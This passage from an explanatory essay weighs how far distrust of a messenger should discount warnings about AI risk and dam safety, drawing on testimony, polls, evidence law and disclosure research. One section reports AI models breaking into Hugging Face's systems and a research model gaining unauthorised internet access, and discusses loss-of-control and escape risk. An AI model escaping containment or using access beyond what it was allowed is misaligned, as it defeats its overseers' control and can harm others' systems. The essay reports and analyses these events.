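But the public had only the company's summary of the review, and the company, which was keeping Altman as chief executive, had an interest in saying that safety was not the issue. In May 2026 a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, produced sworn testimony that complicates the company's account. Dupré (2026) describes the deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Murati testified that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said she did not think he had been telling the truth, and when asked whether he had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, she answered, "Not always."

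Murati also runs a competing company, though the threat of a perjury charge makes her statement more credible than an interview. Her testimony does not refute WilmerHale, since the directors may not have known about this incident. It does blur the distinction between losing trust and worrying about safety, because the alleged falsehood was about a safety check. It also gives outsiders a new reason for concern, because a false statement from the chief executive might be enough to get a model past the safety board.

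The first description of a blunder may thus be wrong, and listeners should allow for this. Suppose that in November 2023 a reader thought there was an 80 percent chance that AI safety advocates were reliable. The reader would have lowered this estimate to 50 percent if the advocates had wrecked a company in a panic about AI, but would have kept it at 80 percent if the dispute was about Altman's honesty. If the panic story seemed 60 percent likely, the estimate should have fallen to 62 percent. If a law firm's review four months later made that story only 20 percent likely, the estimate should have risen to 74 percent. A reader who took the first rumors as fact would have lowered the estimate to 50 percent, and would have had to notice the review to correct it.

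### A resignation and a backlash

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Coxon's posts received more than 170 million views. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, then joined Musk in endorsing ways to pace the development of the most advanced AI.

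Opponents of regulation responded by attacking effective altruism. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) quotes a Pentagon account that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and an under secretary who considered the movement's ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini describe such attacks as an attempt to discredit broader anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The attacks are guilt by association, and the officials offered no evidence that effective altruists believe false warnings more often than true ones.

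Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine spiked after Coxon resigned. Many posts came from accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, though some came from people with no known ties. Johnston concluded that the accusers were running a well-funded campaign to sway the public, which is what they accused others of doing.

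Johnston campaigns against AI companies himself, and searching for accounts that promote a message cannot show how many people without ties to the industry believe it. If he is entirely right, readers have reason to give the attacks less weight, as they would an advertisement. But they would be no closer to knowing whether AI is dangerous, because neither side's funding is evidence about that.

The attacks did not visibly reassure the public. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Coxon's warning was widely reported in the same weeks, so worry might have risen further without the attacks.

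### The critics' case

Some critics of the warnings had much better arguments than the Pentagon. Ball, a British science writer, objected that journalists had hardly questioned where the claims came from and had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He argued that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that the warnings reinforce this myth by implying that AI is so dangerous only because its makers are geniuses.

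Ball's point about expertise is strong. Training a language model teaches someone a lot about language models, but little about how governments would respond to a rogue one or how a species goes extinct. Hubinger's figure of 10 percent is a personal judgment about events with no precedent. Ball gives readers who adopted it because of Hubinger's job a good reason to return to their earlier beliefs. His argument is weaker when he claims, in his subtitle, that the industry itself imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. He mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man worked for an AI company.

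*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) asks readers to imagine that America, instead of asking aviation experts to study the risks of drones, had paid recent graduates and eccentric bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs would grow thumbs and fly drones into people. These researchers live in the same houses and go to the same parties as the drone companies' employees, whom they are supposed to keep in check. When outsiders ask how the dogs will get so clever, the researchers call them technically illiterate. Meanwhile, drones keep hitting passenger jets, and the experts who could have prevented it are out of work.

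The most important point in this satire is that warnings about AI may not be independent. If the people who give them read the same websites, share the same friends and compete for the same grants, a hundred who agree may be little better evidence than one, as with dam agencies that all rely on the same flood model. Goertzel makes a related point about money. He describes Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation as effective altruism's main funder, and notes that Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

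The comparison to dogs is less persuasive. Nobody is spending billions of dollars to breed dogs with thumbs, but companies are spending that much to make AI more capable, and some say their goal is superintelligence. Greenwood is also right that Americans worry about jobs, scams and data centers. That matters for what governments should do first, but it doesn't make extinction any less likely.

Goertzel grants that Coxon is technically capable and that his fear of AI seems heartfelt, but concludes that Coxon had this fear before he began working on advanced language models. The press had presented him as a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was horrified. Goertzel found that in 2021, before that work, Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he was said to have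 received a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation, though Goertzel calls the exact amount "online gossip". Effective altruism's career advisers had long encouraged young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

If that is true, the resignation is weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose a researcher who joined without any fear of AI would have a 10 percent chance of resigning in alarm if the danger were real, and a 1 percent chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the resignation would raise a reader's belief in the danger from 10 percent to 53 percent. A researcher who was already afraid might have a 30 percent chance of resigning in alarm if the danger were real, and a 15 percent chance if it were not. The ratio is then only 2, and the reader's belief should rise from 10 percent to 18 percent. Coxon reportedly left two months before his shares in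 the company would have vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he said but doesn't show that he was right.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics suspect that the companies' warnings are a form of advertising. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of this charge:

- An AI that could kill everyone must also be clever enough to do a customer's office work, so the warnings are hype.
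- Newspapers that write about extinction have less space for plagiarism and water use, so the warnings distract from harms that are already happening.
- If AI is too dangerous for most companies to build, governments may let only a few big ones build it, so the warnings are a way to shut out competitors.

Greenwood makes the last of these charges, comparing the companies' proposals to a regulatory cartel. The companies certainly have a large enough financial motive. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public that November.

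If the charge is almost entirely true, a company might issue warnings 90 percent of the time if AI were dangerous and 80 percent of the time if it were not. Its warnings would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and should raise a reader's belief that AI is dangerous from 10 percent to only 11 percent. As with the tobacco companies' denials, the motive makes the warnings nearly worthless as evidence but does not show that they are false. Critics are therefore wrong to conclude from the motive that AI is safe.

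Alexander answers the charge by arguing that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics without ties to a company. By his account, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. He also points to people who gave up money or influence to speak out. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried.

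The survey is good evidence against the marketing charge but weaker evidence of the danger. People who are worried may be more likely to answer it, and Ball's doubts about expertise apply to academics as well as company employees. The wording of the question matters too. An earlier survey by Katja Grace, which Semafor mentioned in 2023, had a median answer of 5 percent for human extinction, while Alexander's figure also covers outcomes in which people survive but lose control. In a more recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers who took part favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

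Alexander's other evidence is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013 Amodei took part in a discussion, preserved in a 62-page record, of how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. He did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. He cannot have said these things to sell shares in Anthropic, which was founded years later.

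This shows that Amodei's fear did not begin as a sales pitch. Anthropic may now time and word its warnings to suit its business, as even a sincere believer could. But a company that calls its own product deadly takes a commercial risk, because regulators and plaintiffs can quote the warning against it.

Critics can reasonably argue that the warnings come from a closed circle of believers, or that they come from a marketing department, but evidence for one charge is usually evidence against the other. The record of the 2013 discussion shows that Amodei did not invent a danger for profit, but Yudkowsky also took part, which supports Greenwood's complaint that everyone in the field learned from the same few people. Similarly, if Goertzel is right that Coxon feared AI before any company hired him, then he did not get the idea from the companies. The charge of a closed circle is more serious,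 because sincere people who share a mistake will keep repeating it even when it costs them money.

### Why build it?

Greenwood also finds it strange that the companies warning about this technology are the ones building it. They may not believe what they say. The companies' usual answer is that others would build it anyway, perhaps with less care. Suppose that 60 percent of executives who believed the warnings would keep building for that reason, and that 95 percent of those who didn't believe them would keep building too. Someone who was 80 percent sure that an executive was sincere should still be 72 percent sure after learning that the executive kept building.

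People who believe the danger is extreme may also refuse to work on advanced AI, or may leave, as Coxon did. The executives who remain are therefore likely to be less frightened than equally well-informed people outside, so a company head's low estimate of the risk should not reassure anyone much.

If the executives are sincere, the people with the most control over the hazard think it might kill everyone and are going ahead, which is a reason to worry about how they will manage it. Doubts about their sincerity make the companies' warnings weaker evidence of danger, but the charge of hypocrisy does not support the conclusion that there is nothing to fear.

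Many people who fear AI reached that view of Anthropic in November 2026. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The center wrote that Anthropic warns of AI that could improve itself and escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and called on people to reject the company's attempt to gain power. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) summarizes the center's main charges, which are that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitments to pause on its own, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

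More than 1,000 people have signed the statement. Some of them plainly accept the danger, such as Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. They show that someone can completely distrust the source of a warning and still believe the warning, if they have other grounds for it. But the signatories also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The statement repeats Anthropic's warning without endorsing it, so signing it doesn't show whether someone thinks AI is dangerous.

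The signatures are better evidence about the company. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the coalition rare, and people who disagree about nearly everything else are unlikely to share a bias against one firm. Some signatories have ties to competitors, however, and could share one. All of them also signed a text that one organization had prepared, so their agreement does not replace checking the charges.

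### Escapes and pauses

The companies' own accidents may be stronger evidence than anything their employees say. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, by OpenAI's own account, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until October 1. Such incidents are evidence about how well a company can contain its models. If a model got out by pursuing something nobody had asked for, that incident is also evidence about the hazard itself.

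How much such incidents reveal about a company depends on how the public found out. Suppose a well-run company has an escape in 20 percent of years, and detects and reports 90 percent of them. A badly run company has one in 60 percent of years but reports only 30 percent of them, because it misses some and hides others. Each company then has an 18 percent chance of reporting an escape in a given year, so a report is no evidence about which kind of company issued it (the likelihood ratio is 1). People who condemn every company that admits to an escape would be punishing companies for detecting escapes as much as for failing to prevent them.

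An escape that outsiders would have discovered anyway is stronger evidence about how a company is run. If it reaches another company's computers and the victim always makes it public, the news is three times as likely to come from the badly run company as from the well-run one. Someone who had thought a company equally likely to be well or badly run should then be 75 percent sure that it is badly run. The July break-in was therefore probably better evidence about OpenAI's controls than the September incident, which the public knows about mainly because OpenAI disclosed it.

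The pause was partly good news, like the containment building that held at Three Mile Island. A company in a race loses ground when it stops work on its best models, so the decision suggests that somebody at OpenAI had the authority to put safety first. But OpenAI also decided when to resume. Although outsiders could see that work had stopped, they had to take the company's word that it had fixed the problem.

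Lawsuits may eventually provide better evidence, because courts can demand internal records and question witnesses under oath. That is how the public heard from Murati and learned much of what the tobacco companies had known. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies now face lawsuits over the loss of control of their systems.

### Which claims need a company's word

Listing the premises of the spillway argument showed which ones a scandal could weaken. Claims about AI can be sorted the same way.

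| Claim | What it rests on | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A released model can find flaws in software | Tests of the model | Anyone with access to it and enough skill |
| An unreleased model is much more dangerous | The company's word | Outside evaluators, if the company admits them |
| A model escaped from a test | The company's records | The victim, if there was one |
| The company follows its own safety rules | The company's word | Courts, and employees who are free to talk |
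| The company has weakened its safety policy | The versions it has published | Any reader |
| Many AI researchers fear a catastrophe | Surveys | Other survey researchers |
| People could lose control of an AI much more capable than they are | Published arguments, and experiments on weaker models | Anyone who can follow them, though no experiment can settle the matter yet |
| The chance of extinction within ten years is above 10 percent | Personal judgment | Nobody, at present |

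Bankman-Fried's fraud weakens none of these claims, except any that depend on research he paid for. Murati's testimony is relevant to whether a company follows its own rules, and the marketing charge is relevant to what companies say about unreleased models and escapes. Greenwood's complaint about a closed circle applies mainly to the last two rows, where friends can easily adopt one another's assumptions. Readers can respond by looking for people outside the circle who examined the arguments, including those who rejected them.

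The claim about unreleased models will probably cause the most trouble. A company usually knows what its newest model can do months before anyone else, and it has reasons both to exaggerate (to impress investors) and to play down the danger (to avoid regulation). An announcement that an unreleased model is frighteningly capable may well be true, and the later release of similar models can show that it was. Until someone outside the company has tested the model, a reader who no longer trusts the company should believe roughly what they would have believed without the announcement.

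## How policy debates can weigh messengers and arguments

Readers who no longer trust an AI company can wait for outsiders to test its new model, but a legislature often has to vote before then. It also has to decide more than whether to believe the warning.

### Three decisions

Suppose the dam agency asks the legislature for money to strengthen the dam and for the power to do the work itself. Legislators have to decide how likely the dam is to fail, who should manage the danger, and what the law should require. A single vote on the agency's bill combines these decisions, so a legislator who doesn't want the agency to control the money may end up arguing that the dam is safe.

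| Blunder | How likely is a failure? | Who should manage the danger? | What should the law require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embezzlement | Almost no change | Somebody else should hold the repair fund | An outside audit of the spending |
| Wrong flood forecast | Less confidence in the agency's figure of one in ten | Somebody else should forecast, if the errors continue | A second forecast before any expensive step |
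| Jammed gate | More worry about the gates, less confidence in the agency's other findings | Somebody else should maintain the gates | Regular gate tests with published results |

A blunder usually matters most when people are deciding who should manage a risk. A warning that a dam is unsafe may rest on one calculation that other engineers can repeat, but whoever manages the dam must be careful and honest for decades, mostly when nobody is looking. Congress made this kind of choice when it took nuclear regulation away from the commission that also promoted nuclear power, and it did not first have to settle how dangerous reactors were.

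### When a changed belief changes a decision

Even when a blunder should lower the estimate of the danger, the right decision may stay the same. Let *p* be the probability of the loss, *L* its size and *C* the cost of a precaution that fully prevents it. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the cost is C whatever happens. The precaution therefore pays if:

p > C / L

Assume that a weak dam will certainly fail unless somebody strengthens it. Strengthening the dam is then worth the money only if the probability that it is weak is higher than the cost of the work as a share of what a failure would destroy. In the model of a doubtful source, a scandal that halved a resident's trust in the agency lowered the resident's estimate of that probability from 50 percent to 21 percent. If the work costs 30 percent of what a failure would destroy, the scandal reverses the decision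 to strengthen the dam. If it costs 5 percent, the legislature should strengthen the dam both before and after the scandal. If it costs 60 percent, the work was not worth the money even before the scandal.

Legislators can therefore avoid some arguments by asking what the precaution costs before asking how far to discount the agency's warning. They may also want to act somewhat below the threshold, since a town that loses everything cannot make up the loss with money saved on other dams.

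Few precautions work perfectly, and how well they work depends on who carries them out. If the work prevents only a share *e* of the expected loss, the threshold rises to C / (e × L). Suppose again that the work costs 5 percent of the loss. If a competent contractor would prevent 90 percent of the expected loss, the work is worthwhile at any probability above about 6 percent. If a badly run agency would prevent only 20 percent, the threshold is 25 percent, and a belief of 21 percent no longer justifies the spending. The legislature should then hire the contractor instead of rejecting the work, which is still worthwhile if done competently.

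### How courts treat an attack on a witness

American federal courts have written rules on how much a witness's failings should count. Rule 608, as quoted in the Eleventh Circuit's *Annotations and Comments*, allows testimony about a witness's character for truthfulness or untruthfulness, but not testimony that the witness is lazy or cruel. With the judge's permission, a lawyer may also ask the witness about particular acts that bear on truthfulness. But the rule's text, as given in the study guide Crushendo, bars the lawyer from bringing in other evidence to prove those acts. Without this limit, a trial could easily shift from the case itself to the witness's past conduct.

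A separate rule covers criminal convictions. According to Crushendo's *FRE 609 Evidence of Criminal Conviction*, a recent conviction is normally admissible if the crime involved dishonesty or was punishable by more than a year in prison. If the crime did not involve dishonesty, the judge must weigh what the conviction shows about truthfulness against the risk of prejudicing the jury. If the treasurer testified, a lawyer could use the embezzlement conviction against him or her, but could not use it to attack the truthfulness of the chief engineer, who stole nothing.

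Critics think the rule still lets in too much evidence. Northeastern Law Magazine's *In My Opinion* objects to the "dubious logic" that anyone who commits a serious crime has in effect lied to society. According to the article, under common law felons could not testify at all.

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended tightening the rule on admitting past convictions of defendants who testify at their own trials. Courts can now admit a conviction for a crime that didn't involve dishonesty if its value as evidence of untruthfulness outweighs its prejudice to the defendant. Under the proposal, the value would have to outweigh the prejudice "substantially". The committee had found that many courts were admitting convictions for crimes similar to the one charged, which can lead jurors to conclude that the defendant has done it again. Higher courts rarely correct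 this, because a defendant can appeal such a ruling only after testifying. The committee had rejected proposals to abolish the rule. In September, a report to the Judicial Conference (2026), the federal courts' policymaking body, recommended that the Conference approve the change.

### "False in one thing, false in everything"

An older and much cruder approach is the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, or "false in one thing, false in everything". In the early nineteenth century, North Carolina judges held that jurors who caught a witness lying under oath had to disregard the rest of the testimony too. Convicted perjurers could not legally testify, and one judge saw no difference in principle between them and a witness whom the jury had just caught lying.

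Other courts weakened the maxim. In *Finley v. Hunt* (1878), Chalmers, writing for Mississippi's supreme court, called it only "an advisory suggestion to the jury". The Alabama court in *Childs v. State* held that an honest mistake does not justify disregarding everything a witness says. A dissenting judge in *Turner v. State*, another Mississippi case, called the maxim dangerous and wanted any instruction on it to require that the witness had knowingly testified falsely.

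The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore thought the instruction was useless, since jurors may disbelieve a witness without it, and harmful, since lawyers used mistakes in its wording to demand new trials. In the 1970s, Judge Harris of the District of Columbia's appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to give it in an attempted petty theft case.

A legislator who has only the agency's word and follows the maxim would treat the agency's reliability as zero after a single lie, and so return to the prior of 10 percent. If the lie justified only halving the agency's reliability, the legislator's belief should instead be 21 percent. If repairing the dam cost 15 percent of the loss, this error would lead the legislator to reject a repair that was worth making.

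### What carries over to public debate

Legislators can borrow several habits from the courts. They can ask whether a failing bears on truthfulness and, if so, whose. They can treat a lie differently from a mistake, and give less weight to old failings, as the federal rules do with convictions more than ten years old. They can also limit the time given to the treasurer in a hearing on the dam.

The maxim works poorly in policy debates because they usually have more evidence available than one person's memory. Respectful Insolence's *A crank's favorite gambit* (2006) describes the maxim as useful for judging court witnesses but criticizes Holocaust deniers for applying it to history. They look for one eyewitness who got something wrong, as if the rest of the evidence depended on that person. Similarly, one wrong date for the Himalayan glaciers did not invalidate the measurements showing that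 glaciers were shrinking.

Other rules of evidence exist for reasons that do not apply to a legislature. Courts worry about evidence of convictions for similar crimes because a defendant should not go to prison for being the sort of person who commits them. Legislators assessing a dam are not deciding whether to punish anyone, so they can use the kind of inference that a criminal court tries to prevent. If a gate of the same design has already jammed, they should count that as evidence that this dam's gate could jam too.

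A criminal court also needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while a legislature may have good reason to act on a 6 percent chance of disaster. Testimony too doubtful to convict anyone can still justify lowering a reservoir. Legislators who doubt a witness can also send someone to inspect the dam, whereas jurors must decide on the evidence the two sides present.

The advisory committee has also had to consider AI systems, which have no character to attack. It reasoned that nobody can cross-examine them. Its draft Rule 707 would require anyone who offers AI output without an expert witness to show that the output came from reliable methods, reliably applied. Normally an expert would still have to explain the system to the judge, though some commenters on an earlier draft thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The committee is still studying the rule, but if a human messenger's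 character is in dispute, legislators could similarly ask how well the messenger's method has done when somebody else tested it.

### Disclosing conflicts of interest

The most common remedy for a doubtful motive is to make the speaker disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that this can make advice worse. They had 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University play a game in which "estimators" guessed the value of the coins in a jar. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, while "advisers" could examine it closely and suggest a value. They paid estimators for accuracy, but paid some advisers for the accuracy of the estimator's guess and others for how far it exceeded the true value. They told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

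Cain's dissertation gives the results in full. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

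Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate about twice as much, measured against what they privately thought the jars were worth. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers felt less guilty once the estimators had been warned, and that some exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount their advice. The estimators did discount it, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. With disclosure, their average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were further off than without disclosure.

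The setting was artificial, and students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Later research supports the finding about advisers better than the one about their listeners. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, records a successful repeat of a follow-up experiment. Advisers again gave more biased advice about house prices after disclosure, but there was little or no evidence that listeners discounted the advice more or became less accurate. When the researcher combined the results of the two experiments, listeners still lost money because of disclosure.

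Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment on a ferry, where a man offered more than 250 passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he gave no advice, 8 percent chose the ticket, and when he recommended it, 20 percent did. When he added that he would earn a bonus if they chose it, 42 percent did, even though they trusted him less. Many did not want to imply that he was biased or to cost him his bonus.

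This pressure depends on who discloses the conflict and whether the adviser is present. In a related experiment, 84 percent of people followed bad advice when the adviser revealed the conflict, compared with 52 percent when they learned of it from someone else. In another, compliance fell from 88 to 50 percent when people could change their minds after the adviser had left. A legislative committee could easily apply both results by having its clerk read out each witness's interests and by deliberating after the witnesses have left.

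Not all experiments find that disclosing a conflict of interest does harm. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. *Nothing to Declare*, in Psychological Science, reports three experiments with real money in which disclosure could help if advisers were able to avoid the conflict. That gives lawmakers a reason to let experts avoid conflicts as well as disclose them, for example by giving up a consulting contract before advising them.

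Readers who learn of a conflict of interest also have to decide how much to trust the research. Maderer (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers*, reports on a study in which disclosures did not change how a journal's reviewers rated papers. But Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed economists and the American public about invented research findings and found that learning of a conflict lowered trust in a finding by 28 percent on average. The size of the payment made surprisingly little difference. Trust fell by 37 percent when an author had received $10,000 and by 44 percent for $1 million.

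Control over the research mattered more. Trust fell by 52 percent when a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12 percent when the company gave up that right. This seems sensible, since a company with a veto can suppress an unwelcome finding even if the researchers are honest.

Barrios and colleagues also combined reviews of medical research. In observational studies, where researchers do not assign treatments, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times higher with industry sponsorship. The difference was much smaller in randomized trials, probably because random assignment leaves researchers fewer choices that could favor the sponsor. The same conflict of interest should therefore lower legislators' trust in a study much more when researchers had more of these choices.

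### Checks by outsiders and opponents

Disclosure gives people a reason to doubt a source but no other evidence about the risk, which a second investigation provides. Suppose the scandal has left legislators 21 percent sure that the dam is weak, and they hire a new team that has an 80 percent chance of being reliable. If the team works independently and also finds the dam weak, the belief rises to 70 percent. If it finds the dam sound, the belief falls to about 3 percent. A precaution that costs 30 percent of the loss would be worth taking in the first case but not in the second.

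The team has to be free to disagree, and the public has to believe that it is. The inquiries into the climate emails showed how hard this is when the institution under suspicion appoints the investigators. An adversarial collaboration, in which opponents plan a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean, avoids having to decide whose investigators to trust. The agency's engineers and the owner's could agree on where to drill the dam, how many samples to take and how soft the soil would have to be to count as evidence against the dam. Neither side could then report three soft samples and leave out the other 27.

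The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this method for scientific disputes and used it in a dispute with his critic Ralph Hertwig, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They published their joint experiments in 2001 but still disagreed about what some of the results meant. In a much larger collaboration, published in 2025, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on predictions before researchers scanned the brains of 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side abandoned its theory.

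Such projects are unlikely to end a dispute. The forecasters who worked together on AI risk expected even one of their best test questions to narrow their disagreement only slightly. Participants can also break a promise to accept the results, as Anthony Watts did when he rejected Berkeley Earth's. But a legislature doesn't need the opponents to agree, only a result that neither side could have rigged and a list of what they still dispute.

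### Repairing trust

An agency that wants to regain its role will probably begin with a public statement, and people respond to such statements in ways that can mislead them. Kim and colleagues found that apology works better after a failure of competence and denial works better after a failure of integrity, even though they used the same act for both. Students watched a video of a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return, and heard either that she had not known the tax rules or that she had done it on purpose. An institution that can pass off a deliberate act as an honest mistake may therefore recover much more easily.

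In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the applicant was guilty. When the ruling was that she had misfiled deliberately, students trusted her almost as much on most measures if she had falsely denied it as if she had apologized. The researchers call this irrational, and it does look like a mistake, because a false denial is a second, more recent lie.

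In these experiments, people met a stranger once, which is unlike dealing with an agency for years. Brühl, Basel and Kury (2018), in *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, studied organizations in an experiment with 368 people and found that apologizing after an ethical failure both helps and hurts. An apology shows some honesty, but it also confirms the offense.

An apology or a denial is weak evidence of how the agency will behave next year. Changes that would have prevented the failure, such as those the IPCC made after the InterAcademy review, are better evidence. If the treasurer could steal because one person both approved and recorded payments, legislators should ask whether different people now do those two jobs.

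### Rules that need no trust

Legislators can also write the law so that it relies much less on the agency's character. The law could require the agency to publish its measurements, let outside engineers inspect the dam, and release repair money only after those engineers have approved the work. It could also order the owner to lower the reservoir whenever seepage passes a fixed limit, measured by instruments that anyone can read. These rules would protect the town even if the agency were dishonest, and would shield an honest agency from suspicion. People who disagree about the messenger could then support the same law. For example, an AI company's critics and admirers could both accept a requirement that outsiders test its models before release.

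Relying on an audit means trusting the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were not selected for their honesty, but they were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

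The strongest objection is that audits take time. The legislator in the earlier example is 21 percent sure that the dam is weak and can have it strengthened for 5 percent of the loss. Suppose an audit would cost very little and settle the question in a year. If a weak dam has a 5 percent chance of failing during that year, waiting has an expected cost of about 2 percent of the loss, compared with 5 percent for starting work at once, so the legislature should wait for the audit. If that chance is 50 percent, the expected cost of waiting is 11 percent, and the legislature should strengthen the dam now. The two options have equal expected costs when the chance of failure during the audit is about 20 percent.

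A temporary measure can often allow time for the audit. If keeping the reservoir low for a year costs 1 percent of the loss and makes the dam safe for that year, doing that while waiting for the audit costs about 2 percent, even in the urgent case. Some dangers allow no such measure, and a legislature may then have to act on warnings from people it has good reason to doubt.

But "there is no time to check" is itself a claim about the risk, and it often comes from the agency that would be audited. Legislators should discount it like the agency's other statements, and ask whether anyone else can confirm how fast the danger is growing. If they still have to act before an audit, they can make the emergency order expire after a year unless the auditors support it. An agency that wants to keep its powers would then have a reason to let the auditors in quickly.
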